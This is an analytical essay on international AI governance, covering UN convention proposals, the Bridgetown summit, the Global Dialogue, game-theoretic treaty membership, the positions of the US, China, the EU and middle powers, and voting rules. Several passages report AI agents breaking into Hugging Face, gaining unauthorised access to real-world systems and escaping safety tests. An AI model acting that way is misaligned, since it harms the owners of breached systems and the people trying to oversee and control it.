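Singapore, one of the first signatories, has been more specific about the legal form. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he also thought AI might need an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets common technical standards for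 telecommunications. He thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given the superpowers' rivalry and the money at stake. A framework convention fits this view because it can begin without any agreement on limits. But he made the suggestion in a speech, without a draft text or a resolution to open negotiations. President Erdoğan of Türkiye also called for a common international legal framework in the same debate.

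The next push came at a special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN co-hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. More than 250 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year" (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, AFP report in The Express Tribune, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot apply these measures alone.

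Guterres described the request more cautiously at the close of the summit. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report, reports that he asked members to "begin discussions" on the framework. Beginning within a year is realistic, and so is finishing if the framework is a General Assembly resolution with principles and a work plan. A treaty would be much harder, since the climate negotiators already had a mandate to negotiate and still needed 17 months just to agree on a text. Guterres will also not be in office to press for the framework, because his term ends on 31 December, and as of late November governments had not chosen his successor.

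The summit's own declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly calls on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. According to Xinhua, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, added that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. This appeal resembles the Call for Control, but it creates no new body.

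Meanwhile, the Paris Call is working more like a club. In a video message to Bridgetown two weeks after its launch, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. If signatories wrote such a condition into their laws, companies from countries outside the club would have a reason to follow its rules. Until the signatories do so, membership requires almost nothing of them and brings them little benefit.

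### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue is the only forum on AI governance that is open to every UN member by right. Governments take part alongside companies, universities, technical experts and civil society groups (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, in Geneva or New York, mainly to facilitate discussion (Digital Watch, *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

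The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries, about two-thirds on CADE's figure, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. He presumably meant the summits and smaller forums outside the UN, since all member states had negotiated the Global Digital Compact.

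The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN's technology office, in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build real capacity to use it.
- Gaps in electricity, internet access, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop or govern AI, and closing them takes sustained investment.
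- Developers and governments should respect human rights at every stage of an AI system's life, and above all protect children.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring existing initiatives together.

Few governments, if any, would reject any of these points in principle, and none of the points sets a duty that a frontier developer could break. States did not negotiate the summary line by line, so it records the co-chairs' judgement and does not commit anyone.

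EJIL: Talk! is more doubtful about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly in their Geneva statements, but Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not. The blog concludes that states are divided over the need for an approach based on human rights. But silence in a short speech is weak evidence of opposition, and Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention, which has human rights in its title. The blog has a better case on security, where many states asked for some coordination but said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace. It identifies universal access to the technology as the theme most likely to produce commitments.

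A second session will follow in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) says the next co-chairs should work towards "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had proposed that the process deliver a roadmap. Either the common understandings or the roadmap could call for common test methods or suggest that states negotiate a convention. The session cannot adopt a treaty, found an agency or order a company to do anything. Its results would go to the General Assembly, which reviews the Global Digital Compact in September 2027 and could then open formal negotiations.

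Before the Geneva session, Tammsaar told IT-Online he hoped it would spark "AI's San Francisco moment". In San Francisco in 1945, 50 states spent two months negotiating the UN Charter from a draft that the great powers had prepared. The Dialogue, by contrast, meets for two days a year and has no draft to negotiate from.

### Are treaties too slow for AI?

Leading AI companies release new models every few months, while even the quick treaties above took more than three years. If diplomats begin drafting a treaty in 2027, the technology it describes could be out of use by the time it takes effect. Some campaigners therefore want countries to act without waiting for a treaty. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the September speeches by asking every country to introduce licences, liability and market bans immediately. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) also calls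 for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself. National laws can come sooner than a treaty, but they do not bind developers in rival countries.

States have sometimes moved much faster. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents was ready five months after Chernobyl. It entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. In 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a partial nuclear test ban in less than two weeks, and it took effect that October.

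Both cases followed long preparation. IAEA experts had written voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, and the nuclear powers had been discussing a test ban since 1958. The 1963 negotiators also left out underground tests, since banning those would have required inspectors on each other's territory. A fast AI treaty is therefore plausible for incident reports, where governments could adapt existing texts. It is much less plausible for inspections of data centres, where both the technology and the trust are missing.

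An institution can also start work before its treaty takes effect. The treaty that bans all nuclear tests dates from 1996 but has not entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China. A preparatory commission in Vienna nevertheless runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and its network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected site until the treaty is in force. An AI agency could similarly develop tests and collect incident reports in its first years, if its founders paid for a preparatory staff.

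Ratification rules deserve more attention than they get in the AI proposals. A treaty that requires ratification by both the United States and China may never take effect, and one that requires neither could take effect without covering most frontier developers. The IAEA's founding statute required ratification by three of five listed states, so no single state could block it. A similar list for AI would have to account for two countries having about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters.

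A treaty can include procedures that make it faster to amend. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, two-thirds of the parties had to give written acceptance before an amendment took effect, which could take many years. Under the 1974 version, an amendment to the technical rules takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules applied from July 2004. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all of them.

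Even 18 months is long in AI. If better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given model threefold each year, the reduction over 18 months is:

3^1.5 ≈ 5.2

A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train when the parties adopted a threshold would take about 2 × 10^25 by the time the threshold applied. A better treaty would lower the threshold automatically, for example by dividing it by three each year unless the parties vote otherwise. It could also let a technical committee lower the figure at 30 days' notice. Parliaments may object to letting a small group of experts decide which companies need a licence. A fair compromise would be to limit the committee to, say, one reduction a year by no more than a factor of five, and leave everything else to the member states. Provisions like these can keep the number up to date, but governments would have to negotiate again if what they needed to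 regulate changed, for example because computing power was no longer a good measure of danger.

### What part crises have played

Most of these institutions followed a shock. The atomic energy commission of 1946 came five months after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device four months before Eisenhower's speech, and bombs, hijackings and Chernobyl led to the other changes. The climate convention is an exception, since governments negotiated it largely in response to scientific reports and public concern rather than to a single disaster.

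Relying on a crisis would still be a mistake. Lists like this one leave out the disasters that produced little. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, far more than the Chernobyl explosion did in its first months. States adopted a global convention on major industrial accidents only in 1993, through the International Labour Organization, and most have never ratified it. The gas stayed in one Indian city, whereas Chernobyl's fallout reached the countries whose governments then wrote the treaties on nuclear accidents. A crisis also makes states focus on the accident that just happened. The Chernobyl treaties of 1986 dealt with warnings and assistance, and a binding convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994.

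The AI incidents of 2026 have increased attention to AI's risks. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The Call for Control appeared two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and refers to AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments had adopted two treaties, one on notification and one on assistance. Almost five months after the Hugging Face incident, they have signed only declarations, and the United States and China have agreed on an incident channel without published rules. Much of the difference is because the Hugging Face incident did far less damage. But the diplomats of 1986 also had an agency that could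 host the talks and guidelines they could turn into treaty articles. Governments could write such guidelines for AI now, before a worse incident.

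## Why states join an institution or stay out

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a government can want a treaty to succeed while hoping to stay out. If other countries make their AI developers test more and move more slowly, the risk of a serious accident falls for everyone, including countries that carry on as before. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem for environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. He points out that nobody can force a country to join, and members can withdraw. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

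### Ten states and a treaty

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, sets out a version that needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose ten equal states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers. Restraint costs a state 3.5 units and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. The units are invented, and only their ratio matters. If n states restrain their developers:

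gain of a state that exercises restraint = n − 3.5

gain of a state that does not = n

Each state gains 6.5 if all ten exercise restraint and nothing if none does. But a state that abandons restraint saves 3.5 and loses only 1, so it ends up 2.5 better off whatever the others do. If the other nine exercise restraint, for example, it gains 9 instead of 6.5. Every state reasons this way, so without a treaty none exercises restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

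A treaty helps because its members decide together. Barrett assumes that they choose what is best for them as a group and keep their promises. Three members would each lose 0.5 by exercising restraint, so they would not do it. Four members would each gain 0.5. Four is therefore the smallest treaty worth having, and it is also the largest that lasts:

- If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so they stop. The state that left now gains 0 instead of 0.5, which gives it a reason to stay.
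- If a fifth state joins, its gain falls from 4 to 1.5, so it stays out.
- If a treaty has five or more members, any of them can leave and count on the rest to continue without it.

The four members gain 0.5 each, while the six outsiders gain 4 each. Together the ten states gain 26, although they could have gained 65.

In this version of the model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. The table shows this number for other costs, with the benefit still at 1.

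| Cost of restraint | Total gain if all ten join | Stable number of members | Total gain with the stable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 85 | 2 | 17 |
| 3.5 | 65 | 4 | 26 |
| 6.5 | 35 | 7 | 24.5 |
| 8.5 | 15 | 9 | 13.5 |

The more states could gain by cooperating, the fewer members their treaty can sustain. When states give up little by restraining themselves, even two members will continue alone, so almost any member of a larger treaty could leave without ending it. When restraint requires them to give up a lot, the treaty depends on nearly every member staying, but there is much less to gain from it.

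Barrett shows that threats to retaliate against cheats do not raise the limit here, even though governments deal with each other for decades. Suppose a cheat is punished by having to exercise restraint alone for a while, which gives each of the others a benefit of 1. In a world of ten states, the other nine could get 6.5 each by forgiving the cheat at once and returning to full cooperation. They would be tempted to do so, and the cheat knows it. In a world of four states, full cooperation brings only 0.5 each, so the other three prefer to carry out the punishment and the threat is believable.

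### Rules that change the result

Suppose the treaty takes effect only if all ten states join. Each state then has a reason to join, because joining brings it 6.5, while staying out brings it nothing, as there is no restraint by others to benefit from. But the other nine might not keep to the rule. If the tenth refuses, they can drop the clause, restrain their developers anyway and gain 5.5 each, while the tenth gets 9 by staying out. By Barrett's formula, the threat to abandon the treaty is believable only with four states or fewer. Governments do sometimes keep to such a clause, and this can block a treaty. The 1996 nuclear test ban has still not taken effect because some of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

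Without a penalty, a state gains 2.5 more by staying out than by joining, so any penalty on outsiders above 2.5 makes joining the better choice. With a penalty of 3, once four states have joined, an outsider gains 4 − 3 = 1 but would gain 1.5 as the fifth member. Each later state also gains 0.5 more by joining, so all ten join. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring states from free riding outside the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

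But punishing outsiders usually hurts the members too. If each member lost 0.1 for every outsider it punished, four members facing six outsiders would lose 0.6 each, more than the 0.5 they each gain from the treaty. Nine members facing one outsider would each lose only 0.1 of their 5.5 gain. Penalties therefore work much better for completing a large coalition than for starting a small one.

Members could also pay a reluctant state to join. The tenth state's restraint is worth 9 to the other nine together and leaves it a net 2.5 worse off, so a payment of 3 would make everyone better off. But other states would then have a reason to hold out for payment too.

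Barrett assumes that members obey the treaty, so none of these rules concerns cheating, yet membership still stops at four. Perfect inspection of data centres would not by itself persuade a state to join an AI treaty, though it would help with a separate worry, that the state might be the only member keeping the rules.

### What the model leaves out

Real treaties are often larger than the model predicts. According to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, environmental agreements have 25 members on average, and more than three-quarters have over five. Osmani and Tol note that the basic theory cannot explain agreements with very wide membership, such as the Montreal Protocol. Barrett argues that industrial countries had so much to gain from banning ozone-depleting chemicals that each would have wanted a ban even if nobody else had one. It remained to make a ban attractive to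 poorer countries and to stop production from moving to states outside the treaty. A treaty can also have many members because it requires little of them.

States are not equal either. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) gave countries different sensitivities to pollution and found that this did not enlarge the stable coalition, which was very small when it existed at all. Size matters less if a few members supply most of the benefit, and the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Suppose that restraint by either of them gave every state a benefit of 4.5, while restraint by each of the other eight states gave only 0.125. Suppose also that each leader had to give up 6 to restrain itself. Neither leader would act alone, because it would lose 1.5. Together they would gain 3 each, and the deal would collapse if either left, so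 a treaty between the two would be stable. It would also supply nine-tenths of the possible benefit. That is a good reason to want the talks between Washington and Beijing to produce more than a channel for discussing incidents.

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but private companies would exercise most of the restraint, and their wishes can differ from their government's. Roytburg reported that Amodei and Altman went to the UN in September 2026 to ask for the kind of oversight that Trump had just rejected. According to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026), the Call for Control echoes Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global body. An American company might therefore accept an outside check that its government would refuse.

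Barrett also assumes that the benefit of restraint is known, but governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. A government that puts the benefit of each state's restraint at 0.3 instead of 1 would expect to lose 0.5 even if all ten states took part (10 × 0.3 − 3.5). Any government with an estimate below 0.35 would oppose the treaty however many others joined. Better evidence about the risk could change its mind, even if a promise that nobody would cheat had failed to.

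Some officials go further and think that international restraint brings no common benefit, because it slows useful technology and hands power to people who will misuse it, so they see no dilemma to solve. A government that holds this view might still join to avoid a penalty, but it would regard the treaty as coercion and leave when it could. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a government from a free rider, which also has reason to call the risk exaggerated.

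### The United States

The US government objects to international control of AI on any terms. In a 2025 statement to the UN, it called attempts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and said that governance must respect national sovereignty. It offered to work with other countries on innovation but resisted restrictions that could hinder progress. At the General Assembly that September, it said that the UN was the wrong venue and that it would rather work with like-minded nations, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes White House adviser Kratsios as saying in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI would not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

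The other reason states stay out is economic growth. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the United States would watch it closely through its own Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

A week later Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord's main steps are for each company to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The companies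 have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The Call for Control also asks for assessment by outside experts, so the two sides disagree less than the speeches suggest about whether someone should check the developers. They disagree about who should have the power to make a company act on the results. The accord leaves that power with the company's board and gives foreign governments no role.

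The United States' position does not fit the model's free rider very well. Much of the burden of any limit would fall on the United States, because most leading developers are based there, and its government has said that it expects international control to do more harm than good. It also asks other countries to avoid unnecessary restrictions, whereas a free rider would want them to restrain themselves while it carried on.

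The American position is fairly recent. The previous administration signed the Council of Europe's convention and hosted the first meeting of the evaluation network. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, noted the change of tone at the Security Council in 2025. At that year's General Assembly, the United States was alone in pushing back against cooperation on AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A later president could reverse the policy again, so it would be unwise to design an institution that an American government could never join.

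### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China supports international governance and wants the UN to be its main channel. In July 2025 it proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and published a global action plan on AI governance that covers infrastructure, common standards and risk assessment. Premier Li Qiang warned delegates of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Officials described WAICO as a "useful supplement" to the UN in which each country could develop AI in line with its own circumstances (Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*).

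Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported President Xi's statement, a year later, that China had founded the organisation to answer the call of the global South. In November, a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily gave two further reasons, that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are seriously under-represented in it. Both complaints are accurate, though adding another organisation would not obviously reduce the fragmentation.

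According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon as founding members. At the end of July, the state broadcaster CCTV reported eight more signatures, from Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman.

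The WAICO agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force (Magliveras, 2026). China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and Guo said that China was the first state to do so, which left two more ratifications needed.

The agreement covers civilian AI only. According to Magliveras, WAICO's tasks are to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source development, and align national strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these tasks would let it inspect a developer or stop a training run. A Council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the members. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and if all 26 vote, 18 can carry a decision, so China has no formal veto. Magliveras fears that if only three states ratified, a single vote could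 carry a decision, but that could happen only if every other member present abstained. Members can leave with a year's notice.

WAICO hardly has a free-rider problem. Training and technology can go to members first, and members give up almost nothing in return. At the launch, developing countries were offered 5,000 training places, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University. Barrett's theory predicts that such a body would attract members quickly, and WAICO did. Its growth is poor evidence that the same states would follow China into a treaty limiting frontier models, or that China would propose one.

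Critics expect WAICO to spread Chinese norms. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues that Beijing invokes "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. He adds that Beijing's idea of internet sovereignty leaves governments largely free of human rights law. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. But a body that aligns technical standards can influence what its members buy and build for years, so Caster's concern deserves an answer even though WAICO cannot yet bind anyone.

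China does not oppose UN oversight, but so far it has supported governance through forums and training, not through any arrangement that would let outsiders check Chinese developers.

### The European Union

The EU already regulates its own companies through the AI Act, and common rules abroad would reduce any competitive disadvantage. It also cites principle, and has signed the Council of Europe's convention, which commits states that ratify it to AI that respects human rights and takes democratic values into account. Negotiators took about two years and made several trade-offs to reach consensus on that text, according to *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026) by the Berlin think tank GPPi.

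Joining an institution with much weaker rules could therefore be a step backwards for the EU. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's publication, attributes the EU's absence from WAICO to the AI Act's fundamentally different approach, which it considers unlikely to be compatible. It adds that the wider group of European countries around the Council of Europe is missing too, but this is only partly true, because Serbia and Georgia both signed in July. Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024.

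### Middle powers and developing countries

"Middle powers" are states with money or diplomatic influence but without a leading position in AI, such as Canada, Norway and Singapore. Those that signed the Call for Control cited capable systems that have escaped safety tests and exploited security flaws, and warnings from scientists and executives that progress could outrun the ability to manage the risks. The signatories also want countries in every region to have the expertise to judge the technology for themselves. Australia has a clear reason to want this, since its government learned of a break-in from the company responsible for it.

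These states do not act as a bloc. Stanciuc noted that Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the list of 22 September. That week Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. He may have preferred, as a broker, not to sign a text that Washington dislikes, but this is a guess. France, Britain and Japan did sign the Paris Call in November, which requires less of governments.

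Most developing countries have no frontier developers, so a limit on frontier training would barely affect them directly. They have more to fear from rules that keep the technology expensive or out of reach. CSIS found that speakers at the UN in 2025 were mostly united in calling for cooperation on AI, particularly to close the gap between rich and poor countries. Brazil's President Lula has also called for regulating large technology companies and warned against technologies without rules, transparency or ethical limits.

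Kenya and South Africa support the Call for Control and have also signed the WAICO agreement. These positions are compatible because the Call is for oversight of models built elsewhere, the agreement offers training and technology, and neither yet requires much of its supporters. If WAICO and a new UN body later adopted conflicting standards, such countries would have to choose between them, and their choice might depend on who had supplied their computers.

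### Could middle powers found a body without the two leaders?

The argument against an agreement without the United States and China is that most computing power is in those two countries. If the other countries agreed to limit training, they would restrain few of the models that worry them. The limits would burden their own developers, which are already behind, and some would move. American and Chinese companies would benefit from any resulting safety but have no new reason to join. This would be a worse version of Barrett's small coalition, because the states that could offer the most restraint would be outside it.

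The founders could try to penalise states that stay out. The Netherlands, which signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, could withhold ASML's lithography machines, but those machines contain light sources built in California, so the United States also has leverage over ASML. A ban on American models would hurt the members' own businesses, and the United States could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding chips.

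Advocates can reply that a body could be useful before it sets any limits. Members could agree on test methods, run tests together and warn each other about incidents. Each would benefit even if the two leading states never joined, just as industrial countries had reason to ban ozone-depleting chemicals on their own. A government with five good testers would gain from access to fifty colleagues elsewhere. Members could also receive the findings first, which would give outsiders a reason to join.

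Companies strengthen this case because they can accept terms that their government rejects. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Paris Call, although the United States has not. Members could agree that their ministries, hospitals and schools will buy only models that the body's testers have examined. This would burden members much less than a ban, since private firms could still use any model, and a developer that refused testing would lose many public customers. The American government could still forbid its companies to share sensitive results, and the newest models might never reach the testers.

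In 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a treaty against anti-personnel landmines, and 14 months later 122 states signed it in Ottawa, without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 states eventually joined and destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. A farmer in Cambodia or Mozambique benefited when the local army gave up its mines, whatever the great powers did. But with frontier AI, a country could restrain all its own developers and still be harmed by a dangerous model from California or Hangzhou. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

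On balance, middle powers could found a useful body to test models, collect incident reports and set conditions for public purchasing. It should be open to the United States and China from the first day, but its founding agreement should be able to enter into force without either of them. The middle powers could also draft limits on training and prepare methods for checking compliance, but those limits should not take effect until at least one of the two leading countries accepts them.

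## One organisation or several, and who votes and pays

If middle powers found a testing body, it will join many other efforts to govern AI. The UN has its panel and its Dialogue, China has WAICO, and the OECD monitors the G7's code. In Geneva in July 2026, Guterres announced four more initiatives, on child safety, training, funding and environmental transparency (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). Governments could bring this work under one organisation or leave it spread over many, but either way they have to settle who votes and who pays.

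### The record of single bodies

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They call governance centralised when one umbrella body has authority over an issue, but treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade, mostly under the WTO, is near the centralised end, and the environment, with hundreds of separate agreements, is near the other. The paper compares centralised and decentralised governance on six criteria.

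| Criterion | Favours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Other organisations avoid conflict with a strong one |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | One secretariat and one set of meetings cost less, above all for small states and campaign groups |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several | Large negotiations take years, and a single failure affects everything |
| Breadth against depth | Several | Strict rules deter members, and wide membership weakens the rules |
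| Forum shopping | Depends on design | States can move an issue to the body that suits them, which may break a deadlock or water down the result |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | One body can keep rules consistent, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate themselves and try out more ideas |

Separate bodies can work against each other for a long time. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Members of the climate convention were meanwhile trying to cut greenhouse gases, and no organisation had the authority to settle the conflict. The Protocol's members did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

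Cihon and colleagues illustrate slowness with two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%. The later round also covered services and patents and created the WTO, so the number of countries explains only part of the difference.

AI governance already has an example of forum shopping. Canada and France proposed an international AI panel in 2018, and the United States rejected it at the G7 in 2019. The talks moved to the OECD, and the United States joined the resulting partnership in 2020. Changing the venue brought the United States in, but the partnership could only commission research.

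The WTO is the main example of a powerful central body in the 2020 paper. Environmental negotiators have left trade measures out of their treaties for fear of breaching its rules. But in December 2019 its appeals court no longer had enough judges to hear cases, because the United States had blocked new appointments. A country that loses a dispute can now appeal to the empty court and leave the case unresolved, unless it has joined a substitute arrangement that some members set up. One government was able to disable much of the enforcement system for world trade, which is the brittleness that Cihon and colleagues warn about.

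They conclude that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, adds that institutions are hard to change and that founding members may gain a lasting advantage by choosing an institution's first tasks. Cihon and colleagues therefore advised governments to first watch whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps without being told to. Almost seven years later, the existing bodies have done poorly at filling gaps, since none of them covers inspection or emergency response.

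### A regime complex

Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the others, a "regime complex". The one for climate policy includes the UN climate convention, the IPCC, the Green Climate Fund, the World Bank's climate programmes and a network of cities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a regime complex for AI and gave three reasons it would suit the technology. Different institutions can work on science, access and military use at the same time. Each can choose its own members, so a task that needs only a few capable states does not have to wait for all 193 UN members. Work can also begin with declarations and shared norms while treaties are still out of reach.

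The prediction has held up well so far. The Carnegie Endowment also listed the drawbacks: gaps, duplication and rival bodies that dissatisfied powers set up to undermine existing ones.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, go further and call efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature". They compare a good system of governance to the internet, where a message can take another route if one connection fails. Likewise, if the G7 is deadlocked, the OECD may still make progress. They also think duplication is useful, because several bodies trying the same task amount to a natural experiment.

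This works for some tasks. If three institutes test the same model and one makes a mistake, the other two may notice. But the comparison with the internet works less well for rules that somebody wants to evade, because a developer could get around a strict regulator by moving to a country in a different network, much as a message gets around a broken cable.

### Where one gap is enough

Some tasks succeed only if nobody is left out, which economists call a "weakest-link" problem. Eradicating smallpox is the standard example, since one infected district could have spread the disease everywhere again. WHO coordinated a single global campaign, which traced the last natural case to Somalia in 1977.

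A ban on training a certain kind of model would be similar. Suppose 20 countries could host such a training run, and each has a 95% chance of applying the ban properly, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 do so is:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

So even if a rule worked almost everywhere, there would be about a two-in-three chance of a gap somewhere. For expert reports, the same failure rate would mean one weak report in 20, and governments could read the other 19.

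The best case for a central body therefore covers only three tasks: keeping a register of advanced chips, receiving incident reports from everywhere, and keeping a list of stolen models. The chip register should be central because a chip that leaves one country's list has to appear on another's. Two registers with different members and formats could lose track of thousands of chips even if both were accurate.

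But a central body closes a gap only if the country responsible for it joins. The dilemma between broad membership and strict rules is at its worst here, because the rules that most need every country to take part are also the strictest. A single register that states agree to fill in, with no power to punish anyone, would be easier to start than a single regulator. Several bodies can continue to handle scientific assessment, training and the exchange of test methods at little risk.

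### Who could block a restriction

Suppose an international body wants to suspend a new American AI model until the model passes further tests. Whether the body can depends on its voting rule, and existing organisations use four very different ones.

In the UN General Assembly each state has one vote, and decisions on important questions need two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 193 members vote, 129 have to agree, so 65 can block a decision. The 65 smallest members could therefore block a decision with only about 1% of the world's population, while the United States could not block one alone. But a General Assembly resolution on AI would be a recommendation, which AI developers could ignore.

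The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, weights votes mainly by each member's financial contribution, or quota. The United States has 16.49% of the votes on its Board of Governors, Japan 6.14%, China 6.08% and Germany 5.31%, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025). Ordinary decisions need half of the votes, but some major ones need 85%. The other members together hold only 83.51%, so the United States can veto those major decisions. China, India, Russia and Brazil together hold 13.52%, just short of what they would need for a veto. Changing the IMF's founding treaty requires the approval of three-fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes, as the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* sets out.

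A member's share of the votes can differ from its power to decide the outcome. Petróczy measures that power with the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a winning group would lose if a given member left it. At the 50% threshold, the United States has 23.26% of the power, well above its share of the votes. At 85%, its share of the power falls to 2.91%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's, because almost every group that reaches 85% only just does so and would fall short if any large member left. The index therefore does not show that, of these four, only the United States can block a decision alone. Shares of power would be closest to shares of votes at a threshold of about 58%. Decisions would also be rarer, since only 26% of all possible groups would win, compared with about half at 50%.

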